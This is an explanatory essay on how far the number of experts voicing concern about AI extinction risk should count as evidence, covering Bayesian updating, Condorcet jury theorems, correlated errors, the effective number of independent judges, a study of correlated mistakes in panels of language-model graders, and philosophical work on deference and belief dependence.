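# How much the breadth of expert concern about AI risk should raise confidence

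## What is being asked when experts are counted?

In recent years, many people who build or study artificial intelligence have said publicly that it could cause human extinction or something nearly as bad. Others in the field find the idea far-fetched. Most people who want to know whether to worry will never be able to check the arguments themselves, because the arguments depend on how machine-learning systems behave, how fast they will improve, and what a machine smarter than its makers would do. But outsiders can look at which experts hold each view and how many do.

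Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes a novice who has no opinions in a field, or none he trusts enough to judge the experts by, but who still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: how the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree, what credentials and appraisals they have earned, what interests might bias their judgement, and how often they have been right before. Counting experts provides only the second kind, which is the one most headlines about AI risk rely on.

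Counts of experts come from signed statements, surveys and forecasting tournaments. The statements include the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction that AI scientists and public figures endorsed in 2023, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to help develop the means to control the pace of automated AI development. The best-known survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covered researchers who had published at the field's top venues. In one forecasting tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* revisits it.

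### Extinction, catastrophe and superforecasters

Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, but surveys often ask about a wider range of outcomes. One question from the 2023 survey, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts for its own audience, covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects people to survive indefinitely under machine rule should also answer that question with a high probability.

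Forecasting studies define catastrophe more exactly, because forecasters need an outcome that somebody could check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines it as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. With a population of some eight billion, that threshold is 800 million deaths, which would leave most of humanity alive. A permanent loss of control in which nobody died would therefore count for the survey question but not for the forecasting question. A war that AI caused and that killed a billion people would count for the forecasting question, but not for the survey question if the survivors recovered.

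Superforecasters earn that title through an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. They don't need training in machine learning. They are compared here with concerned experts, meaning people with relevant expertise who have said, publicly or in a survey, that AI poses a serious risk of extinction or comparable catastrophe.

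### What one expert's opinion is worth

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move someone, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a 20% probability has odds of 1:4, one chance of being true for every four of being false. The odds form of Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives from the axioms of probability, comes to this when there are only two possibilities, that the claim is true or that it is false:

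new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by 3 gives odds of 3:4, or about a 43% chance that a patient who tests positive is sick.

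An expert's opinion can serve as the test. Suppose a town thinks there is a 20% chance that its bridge is unsafe and asks a cautious engineer, who would condemn 90% of unsafe bridges and 30% of safe ones. If the engineer condemns the bridge, the town should raise its estimate to 43%.

Much depends on the 30%. An engineer who condemned every bridge would be right about all the unsafe ones, but the ratio would be 1 and the town would learn nothing. Similarly, the weight of a warning about AI depends on how likely the person would be to give it even if the danger were small. Credentials do not settle that. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most survey respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis", as he put it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If he is right, the ratio for a single answer may be close to 1, however distinguished the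 respondent.

The result also depends on the starting odds. A town that began at odds of 1:99 would end at 3:99, about 3%, after hearing the same engineer. Two readers can therefore agree completely about how good the experts are and still reach very different beliefs.

### The second expert

Suppose a second engineer, just as good, also condemns the bridge. If the ratio of 3 applies again, the odds go from 3:4 to 9:4, or 69%. Ten such engineers would multiply the original odds by 3 ten times, a factor of about 59,000, and the town could be more than 99.99% sure. People do a rough version of this calculation in their heads when they hear that a thousand experts agree.

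The ratios multiply in this way only if the opinions are independent once the truth is fixed. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. A person is more likely to read ten different newspapers that all took a story from one news agency, and feel that ten papers have confirmed it. The headlines and perhaps the wording differ, but all ten rely on the same reporter at the scene and will repeat any mistake that reporter made.

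Goldman shows with a little algebra where the extra evidence goes. Let A and B stand for two experts each endorsing a claim H. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is

P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)]

The first bracket is what A's opinion is worth alone, and the second is what B adds, given A's opinion. If A is a guru and B a follower who believes whatever the guru believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so their ratio is 1 and B adds nothing. A follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds nothing, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. For B to add anything, B must be more likely to agree with A when A is right than when A is wrong.

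Most real cases lie between the copy and the fresh inspection. Suppose the second engineer tosses a coin. On heads she signs the first engineer's report unread, and on tails she inspects the bridge herself. She then agrees with the first engineer 95% of the time if the bridge is unsafe and 65% of the time if it is safe. Her agreement is therefore about 1.46 times as likely if the bridge is unsafe, compared with 3 times for a full inspection, and it raises the town's confidence that the bridge is unsafe to 52% rather than 69%. Condorcet's jury theorem and a formula for the effective number of independent sources extend this reasoning from two judges to thousands.

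Experts can agree and still be independent in the sense that matters here, which is that their errors are unrelated. Two good engineers will usually agree because both are looking at the same bridge, and that sort of agreement is what makes them worth asking. But they can also share an error without copying each other. If both learned from a manual that overstates the danger of a certain kind of rust, they can inspect the bridge on different days, never meet, and make the same mistake.

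The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about where the experts got their views should treat those experts as independent, and so may simply count them, until he has a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same person or group that independence is a poor default. He did allow that scientists who criticise each other's work may deserve a presumption of partial independence. Whether AI researchers deserve it depends largely on how much they criticise each other's work.

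Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, made this inference after *Pacing the Frontier* was published. Quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), he pointed to the industry's "many bitter rivalries" and took the consensus across companies as a warning to heed. In terms of the ratio, his reasoning is that rivals would seldom all endorse the same thing if it had no merit. Rivalry does make loyalty to a common employer a poor explanation of the agreement, but there are other explanations, such as that the signatories have read the same papers, or that companies afraid of losing ground to each other may all stand to gain from a rule that binds everyone at once.

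Readers seldom discount repeated sources unless prompted. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, plus one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with the third group, agreement was 15 points higher in the first group and 13 points higher in the second, and the two-point difference between them was well within chance. Most participants could later identify which sources they had seen, so they had not missed the repetition.

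Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal, because these readers may have assumed that each journalist had vetted the expert, which would make four citations four checks of a sort. The students could not have verified anything, yet the researchers found nearly the same gaps, 12 points and 11. The effect persisted even among people who had said, moments earlier, that independent sources are more believable.

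### Three claims that agreement might support

Even if we knew how many independent opinions the concerned experts amount to, it would still be unclear what those opinions are evidence for. People who point to the agreement may want to conclude that the risk deserves serious attention, that its probability is above some figure such as 10%, or that a particular account of how it would happen is right. A single expert's signature can be strong evidence for one of these conclusions and almost no evidence for another.

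The conclusion that AI risk deserves attention requires the least evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9% and concludes that the scenarios "deserve serious attention rather than dismissal as science fiction" because knowledgeable people assign them so much probability. Neither the wide spread of estimates nor a good deal of copying among experts weakens this argument much. In the bridge example, a town that would order a full survey at a one-in-three chance of danger needs to hear from only one engineer, while a town that wants to be 90% sure before it demolishes the bridge needs to hear from four, all independent. Even if a thousand signatures reflected only a handful of separate sources, that might still be enough to justify looking into the matter.

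Getting from there to a ranking of risks is harder. The Center for AI Safety statement places extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and expertise in AI covers only one side of that comparison.

A claim that the probability of extinction is above 10% needs more support than a claim that the risk deserves attention. It is also not obvious what would make the 10% claim true, since extinction will either happen or not, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that nobody has access to an objective probability of it. The most workable reading is that a careful judge would arrive at a probability above 10% from all the evidence now available. An expert's estimate is then an imperfect report of what that evidence supports. An estimate of 3% supports the claim that the risk deserves attention but counts against the 10% claim. A signature on a statement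 that gives no number is hardly evidence about the figure, since people who think 2% and people who think 60% can both sign.

Published estimates are less helpful than they look. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is listed at 10–20% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and at 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), though both papers cite Wikipedia's collection of such estimates. Both also list Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%. His figure is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and it includes misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself. Anyone counting the experts who put the risk of extinction above 10% would have to decide whether to include him.

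Agreement among the concerned experts gives least support to any particular account of how the disaster would happen, because they do not share one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* presents several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity quickly because people are made of, and depend on, resources it could use. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, the state and other systems, with no single moment of takeover. The comments under *Pacing the Frontier* vary as much. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI. Dawn Song of Meta points to AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. Christian Ryan of Anthropic writes about the liberties of the free world.

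If experts whose overall estimate is 10% were split evenly between four mutually exclusive accounts, each account would get 2.5% on average, and quoting their 10% in support of Bostrom's would be a mistake. The variety is still useful for judging the overall risk. If every signatory had relied on Bostrom's argument, a single flaw in it would undermine all of their opinions, whereas people who became worried for different reasons are less likely to all be wrong.

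## How much are many correlated judges worth?

A large group of judges can be far more reliable than any of its members. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved this in 1785 for juries voting on a question with two possible answers. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his theorem for an odd number of jurors, so that no vote can tie. They assume that the jurors are independent and that each has the same probability p, between 1/2 and 1, of voting for the right answer. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the jury grows.

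Suppose each juror is right 60% of the time. Three jurors are all right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 jurors the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%. A majority of 1,001 would be wrong less than once in a billion votes. The theorem also implies that adding jurors makes the majority less reliable if each juror is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

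The assumption that all jurors are equally good matters least. As Arrhenius and Markström explain, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the jury grows if the jurors' average p stays above 1/2 by some fixed amount. The independence assumption matters much more. If jurors vote independently, each vote for a claim multiplies the odds on the claim by p/(1 − p) and each vote against divides them by the same number, so only the margin counts. For jurors who are right 60% of the time, that number is 1.5. A vote of 520 to 480 should then multiply an observer's odds on the claim by about 11 million, exactly as a vote of 40 to 0 would.

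Hardly anyone would think that a profession split 52 to 48 had settled a question. A thousand independent jurors who were each right 60% of the time would almost never divide so evenly, so the split would be a sign that at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

### Correlated opinions and correlated errors

Even the two independent bridge engineers have correlated opinions. If one bridge in five is unsafe, each engineer condemns 42% of all bridges (90% of the unsafe ones and 30% of the safe ones). If their opinions were unrelated, they would both condemn 17.6% of bridges (0.42 × 0.42). They both condemn 23.4%, because each is more likely to condemn an unsafe bridge than a safe one. Their opinions have a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

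The second engineer, however, is no more likely to condemn a safe bridge when the first has wrongly condemned it. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation that remains once the truth is held fixed, and here it is 0. The second engineer's report therefore keeps its full likelihood ratio of 3. A survey in which most experts agree measures how much their opinions coincide, which is not enough to determine ρ.

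*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of independence, according to whether we hold fixed the truth, the other shared causes of the opinions, both, or neither. Condorcet's theorem requires independence with the truth held fixed, which fails as soon as anything besides the truth influences more than one judge. Suppose jurors think better of defendants on sunny days. Even if we know that a defendant is innocent, one juror's vote is a clue to the weather, and so to how the other jurors voted.

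Shared evidence has the same effect. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer should conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors' errors were independent, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

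One way to restore independence is to hold the evidence fixed along with the truth, since jurors who saw the same witnesses may well interpret them independently. But Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that Condorcet's other assumption, that p is above 1/2, then fails. If an innocent man looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage, most jurors will get his case wrong, and p for that case is well below 1/2. They conclude that no single description of the situation makes both assumptions plausible.

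*Independent Opinions?* replaces Condorcet's theorem with one that allows for misleading evidence. Every question is either easy, so that each judge is right with probability p, or hard, so that each judge is right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of questions that are easy. If 80% of questions are easy and p is 0.6, a single judge is right 56% of the time, while the majority of a very large group is right almost 80% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. For a single question, such as whether AI threatens human survival, the limit is the probability that the evidence everyone shares points the right way.

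### Following a leader

Judges can also influence each other directly. In a model that Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published in 1989, each voter forms a judgement that is right with probability p, but then has a fixed chance of dropping it and copying an opinion leader's vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that, as the number of voters grows, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), but not otherwise. When p is 0.6, that threshold is one in six.

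To see why, suppose that voters follow the leader 20% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves, with a 60% chance of being right. When the leader is wrong, only 48% of voters are right (80% × 60%), so the majority of a large crowd will be wrong. When the leader is right, 68% of voters are right. The majority therefore always matches the leader. If the leader is no more reliable than anyone else, the majority of a million such voters is only as reliable as one of them.

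Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates a leader's influence into covariances and correlations, so that results about leaders can be compared with results about correlated voters. In the simplest case, where the leader is as accurate as the voters, the error correlation between any two voters is the square of each voter's chance of following the leader, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Someone who compared the records of two such voters would probably not notice that they had a leader in common.

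An observer who knew all the rates could do better than follow the majority. In this example, if 52% voted for an answer, that would mean the leader had backed it and was wrong, since a right answer backed by the leader gets 68%. This is little help with real experts, because nobody knows how often they defer or to whom.

### The effective number of judges

Experts sometimes give estimates rather than votes, and for estimates there is a simple formula. Suppose n judges each estimate the same quantity. Their errors average out to zero in the long run and all have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of the n estimates also has an error, and its variance is

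[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The term nσ² comes from each judge's own error, and the other term comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing a judge with a different judge. If the judges were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be just as precise:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

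Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they found the equivalent number of independent sources by matching the error variance left after a decision maker consults each set.

Survey statisticians use the same formula when a survey interviews people who live near each other and so tend to give similar answers. They call its denominator the design effect, a term associated with the statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose interviewers talk to 20 people in each of 50 villages, and answers within a village have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 1,000 interviews are worth about 513 independent interviews.

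For panels of judges in which every pair has the same correlation, the formula gives these effective numbers:

| Error correlation (ρ) | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

So a thousand judges are worth about ten independent ones when ρ is 0.1, and about 3.3 when it is 0.3. The last column gives the ceiling, 1/ρ. There is a ceiling because each judge's error can be treated as the sum of a part that all the judges share and a part that is the judge's own, with ρ as the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging cancels the judges' own errors but leaves the shared error unchanged, so an error with variance ρσ² remains however many judges there are.

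The formula is very sensitive to small correlations when the group is large. At a ρ of 0.001, a thousand judges are worth 500 independent ones. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces that number from 91 to 10, while the same increase takes away less than half the value of ten judges. Anyone who wants to discount a thousand experts properly therefore needs a fairly good estimate of ρ, which is hard to get for experts on AI risk.

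### From precision to belief

The effective number also governs how far the judges should change someone's mind, at least if their errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that each judge reports a level of concern on some scale. The reports centre on μ₁ if a claim is true and on μ₀ if it is false, and the errors have the same variance and correlations in both cases. If the judges' average report is x̄, and M is the midpoint between μ₀ and μ₁, then

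log of the likelihood ratio = effective number × (μ₁ − μ₀)(x̄ − M) / σ²

If a single judge reported x̄, the log-likelihood ratio would be (μ₁ − μ₀)(x̄ − M) / σ². For the whole group, it is that amount multiplied by the effective number. Multiplying the logarithm by a number raises the ratio to that power, so if one such report has a likelihood ratio of 3, the group's ratio is 3 raised to the power of the effective number.

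For a thousand judges at ρ = 0.1, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 to the power of 9.9, or about 54,000. At ρ = 0.3 it is about 39. Someone who began at 10% would move to 99.98% in the first case and 81% in the second. Ten good independent judges provide a great deal of evidence, so a thousand judges can still be very informative when correlation reduces them to about ten effective ones.

Weak judges are worth much less. If each report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, the thousand would take the same person from 10% to 40% at ρ = 0.1, and to 17% at ρ = 0.3. Discounting for correlation gives the number of independent opinions the thousand amount to, but the size of the update also depends on how much evidence each opinion provides.

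### Judges who come in groups

Colleagues at one company probably share more of their errors than people at different companies do. Suppose the n judges belong to groups of equal size m, with error correlation ρw between members of the same group and ρb between members of different groups. Each judge then has m − 1 partners with correlation ρw and n − m partners with correlation ρb. Adding up the variance of the average as before gives

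effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρw + (n − m)ρb]

As a check, this formula reduces to the earlier one when ρw and ρb are equal. When members of a group always make identical errors and errors are uncorrelated between groups, it gives n/m, the number of groups.

If a thousand judges are split evenly among 20 organisations, with a correlation of 0.4 between colleagues and 0.05 between judges in different organisations (ρb), they are worth 14.7 independent judges. Halving the correlation between colleagues raises the effective number to 17.2, while halving the correlation between organisations raises it to 22.5. The weaker correlation has the larger effect because each judge shares the panel with 950 judges from other organisations and only 49 colleagues. With a hundred thousand judges in organisations of the same size, at the original correlations, the effective number would be 19.9, close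 to the ceiling of 1/ρb, which is 20.

If strangers' errors were uncorrelated, there would be no ceiling. The thousand judges would be worth 48.5 independent judges, and a hundred thousand would be worth more than 4,800. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general result of this kind. Even when voters are significantly correlated, a suitably chosen voting rule leads a large population to the right answer, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. Local influence is therefore much less harmful than influence that reaches everybody.

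*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reports a similar result from simulations. The simulated voters know nothing at first and repeatedly copy or oppose the people they meet, including a few leaders who never change their minds. When a few well-connected hubs dominate the network, votes are more correlated and the majority is right less often. In ring-shaped networks, where people mostly influence their neighbours, votes are less correlated and the majority is right more often.

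### Why votes are harder than estimates

A person either signs a statement or does not, so signing is more like casting a vote than giving an estimate. The effective number of judges is less well justified for votes than for estimates.

It does appear in a guarantee that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 for majorities of dependent voters, and which Arrhenius and Markström restate. If all voters have the same p and all pairs the same correlation, Ladha's result simplifies to

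probability of a correct majority ≥ (p − 1/2)² / [(p − 1/2)² + p(1 − p) / effective number]

If a thousand judges are each right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.1, the majority must be right at least 85% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the guaranteed minimum falls to 29%, which is too low to be useful.

The true figure can be much higher than the guarantee. For 101 independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time, Ladha's result guarantees only 81%, but the majority is right 98% of the time. Negative correlation can also help a jury. Arrhenius and Markström give the extreme example of a jury in which exactly a bare majority of jurors is right every time, and every possible bare majority is equally likely. Each juror is barely better than a coin toss, but the jury never errs, because one juror's mistake makes the others slightly more likely to be right.

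In 2010 the economist Serguei Kaniovski explained why no exact rule can replace this guarantee. As Braha and de Aguiar describe his argument, the accuracy of each judge and the correlation between each pair do not determine how often large numbers of judges are wrong together. Two panels can match on both measures and still differ greatly in how often their majorities are right.

Suppose there are two made-up panels of 1,001 judges. In the first, every judge is right 75% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. In the second, every judge is right 90% of the time on a fifth of the questions and 52.5% of the time on the rest. In both panels, each judge is right 60% of the time overall, and the error correlation between any two judges is about 0.094. By the formula, each panel is worth about 11 independent judges, whose majority would be right 75% of the time.

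Neither panel comes close to that figure. In the panel whose members sometimes fall to 45% accuracy, the majority is right only half the time, which is worse than asking one member. In the panel whose members never fall below 52.5%, the majority is right about 95% of the time. A large group's accuracy depends mostly on how often most of its members are wrong about the same question, and pairwise correlation is a poor measure of that.

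*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) gives an exact formula for correlated juries, but the formula requires assuming that there are no correlations among three or more jurors beyond what the pairs already imply. In this model, three jurors who are each right 60% of the time and whose votes have a correlation of 0.4 reach the right verdict 59% of the time, slightly less often than one juror alone.

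Their assumption also limits how much correlation the model can describe. For a thousand equally correlated jurors, the maximum is about 0.002, so the model can't describe a thousand signatories with a ρ of 0.1. Kaniovski and Zaigraev think the model suits committees and expert groups better than electorates.

### One argument that persuades everyone

Additional judges add the least when they all depend on a single argument or body of evidence. Suppose that one argument for a claim circulates among the experts. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that the argument looks convincing, in which case it convinces everyone. If the claim is false, the chance is 30%. When all the experts agree, the likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.3 = 3, whether there are ten experts or ten million. Someone who thought the claim 10% likely, at odds of 1:9, should move to odds of 3:9, or 25%.

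Real experts do not all react alike, and Dietrich and List's model allows for this. Its jurors share a body of evidence that is sometimes misleading, and each has some probability of reading it as an ideal observer would. With the same 90% and 30%, and jurors who read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, one juror's vote for the claim raises its probability from 10% to 18%. Two such votes raise it to 23%, three to 24%, and five to just under 25%, after which further such votes make almost no difference. Extra jurors can only make us surer that the evidence points toward the claim, and that evidence may still be misleading.

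The formula for estimates would badly overstate the jurors' combined ratio here. The error correlation between two of these jurors is 0.17 if the claim is true and 0.32 if it is false, so the formula would cap the group at six or three effective jurors. Raising one juror's ratio to those powers would give a combined ratio of about 50 or 8, but the actual limit is 3.

The observer can reach the limit without a unanimous vote. Dietrich and List prove that, in a very large jury, a vote that splits in the proportion expected from jurors of that skill is as informative as a unanimous one. With these numbers, a vote of 80% in favour would also take the observer to 25%. They point out that if a criminal conviction requires 95% certainty and the evidence cannot provide it, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

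A higher ceiling requires better or more varied arguments. To take someone from 10% to 95%, the experts' agreement would need a likelihood ratio of 171. A single argument that convinces every expert 90% of the time when the claim is true could convince them all only about once in 190 times when it is false. It may be easier to find several arguments that fail for unrelated reasons. Two such arguments, each with a ratio of 3, would take the person from 10% to 50%, and three would take them to 75%.

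All of this assumes that experts contribute nothing beyond their reading of the shared argument. An expert who tests that argument against separate evidence before accepting it may contribute more.

### A panel of language models

Researchers can directly measure how correlated judges' errors are when the judges answer many questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Companies often use panels of such models to grade other models' output, hoping that different models will make different mistakes.

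In the main test, each of the nine models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51.

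The average error correlation was 0.39. The formula then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective judges. Adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6, and five models would have been worth almost 2.

An effective number of 2.2 does not determine how accurate the models' majority should be, because they were voting rather than giving estimates. Kohli therefore simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of mistakes as the real models, and as often on easy, medium and hard pairs, but independently of each other. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model, at 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed.

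The effective number hardly changed on two more sets of language questions and a test in which the models chose the better of two chatbot answers, staying between 2.0 and 2.5. The majorities fell short of independent panels by 14, 8 and 7 points on those tests. The gaps were smaller where the models were more accurate and so had fewer errors to share. Weighting the more accurate models more heavily, or estimating each model's error rates with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap.

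Part of the correlation could arise because some questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs that people had found similarly difficult. This lowered the average correlation to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original 0.39. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six independent ones on the same questions. This estimate is rougher than the figure for the models because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and draws their answers from the pooled labels. It also describes people labelling sentences, a very different group from specialists who have spent years reading each other's work.

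Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions.

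## Does an expert who learned the argument from others still add evidence?

Most people who hold a view on a technical question met the main argument in a paper or a conversation and found it convincing. Goldman's algebra gives a follower no weight if the follower is as likely to agree with a leader who is wrong as with one who is right. But Goldman also describes two ways a second expert can earn some weight. She may reach the view by a separate route, such as her own experiment. Or she may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first expert never considered, and agree only after answering them. In the second case, her agreement adds evidence even though she got the view from somebody else, because she would have rejected it if one of the objections had held up.

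Later philosophers have argued that followers can do much less than this and still count.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007) replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general, even when applied to people who never examine the claim itself. Alves and Posselt explain his reply in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of weather forecasting. People who are bad at forecasting the weather can still be good judges of forecasters, so if several sensible people rely on the same forecaster, that is a reason to trust her.

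Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, and a forecaster predicts rain. A listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. Her prediction raises the chance of rain to 70%. The listener then learns that a neighbour, who knows nothing about the weather, follows this forecaster. If the neighbour follows 80% of good forecasters and 30% of useless ones, the chance of rain rises to 79%. A second neighbour who chose her independently and with equal skill would raise it to 85%. However many neighbours follow her, the chance cannot exceed 90%, because they can show at most that she is a good forecaster.

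This example is consistent with Goldman's algebra. The neighbour is more likely to be following the forecaster if the forecaster is right about tomorrow (62%) than if she is wrong (38%), because a forecaster who is wrong is more likely to be useless. The neighbour therefore passes Goldman's test. The guru's followers fail it because they would have believed him whatever his record.

Coady applies the argument to climate science, where many scientists who accept that humans are warming the planet have relied on colleagues for the evidence. In a review of Coady's book, Alexandra (2014) finds this application persuasive because scientists know enough about scientific method to recognise competent colleagues.

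Alexandra is less convinced when Coady extends the argument to rumours. Coady reasons that people mostly repeat rumours they find plausible, so a widespread rumour has passed many small tests. Alexandra answers that people judge plausibility partly by what they already believe. The blood libel, the false story that Jews murdered Christian children for their rituals, spread among antisemitic populations in medieval Europe, and its spread was no evidence for it. But research since the 1940s has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. Employees often have something to lose by believing a false rumour, some of them know relevant facts, and they know which colleagues are unreliable.

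Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady. Christensen and Lackey (2013) write in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on disagreement that she challenges the assumption that several equally competent opponents count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Lackey says that people who take a belief entirely from someone else can still do so autonomously, by assessing the source's reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with what they already know.

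Alves and Posselt illustrate this with food analysts. Catarina says a pizza contained gluten, and Daniel says it did not. Abigail never tested the pizza, but she hears both explanations and sides with Catarina, whose work she knows and trusts. On Lackey's view, Abigail's opinion adds to Catarina's. If Abigail repeated whatever Catarina said, her opinion would add nothing, but Lackey thinks such a person is not a rational judge in the first place, so we would not need a principle about independence to explain why her opinion doesn't count.

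### Agreement that an outsider could have predicted

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defends the principle that Lackey rejects, but he defines dependence differently. On his definition, one person's belief depends completely on another's if an outsider who learned the second person's belief could have predicted the first person's with certainty. The outsider must judge this as if neither person had answered yet.

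Barnett's main example is a logic exam in which Beth and Chad each get five questions in six right. An outsider who sees only Beth's answer should be 83% confident in it. If Chad works separately, the probability that both are right is 25/36 and the probability that both are wrong is 1/36, so seeing them agree should raise the outsider's confidence to 25/26, or 96%. If Chad always copies Beth, it should stay at 83%. Barnett also considers a case where Chad copies Beth's answers but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake, so their agreement should raise the outsider's confidence to 91%.

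Lackey's careful follower is therefore only partly dependent. Chad's decision to copy Beth is evidence that he considers her reliable, which is useful if the outsider did not know beforehand whether he would. If the outsider already knows that Chad has vetted Beth and trusts her, his copying adds nothing more, because his good opinion of her would be worth just as much if he had missed the exam.

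People can also be completely dependent in Barnett's sense without ever having met. Suppose millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, all using the same rule, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody can misapply. Each may have discovered the rule alone. When they all say that a chicken is male, an outsider should be 90% confident, just as if only one of them had said so. If a single person with a different but equally reliable rule says that the chicken is female, the outsider's confidence should drop to 50%. Lackey cannot dismiss the millions as irrational, so this is a stronger case against her than the parrot.

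A follower may be more reliable than the people she follows and still add no evidence. Barnett describes a student who surveys three friends and adopts the most popular answer. Her answers may be better than any one friend's, but someone who has already seen all three friends' answers learns nothing from hers.

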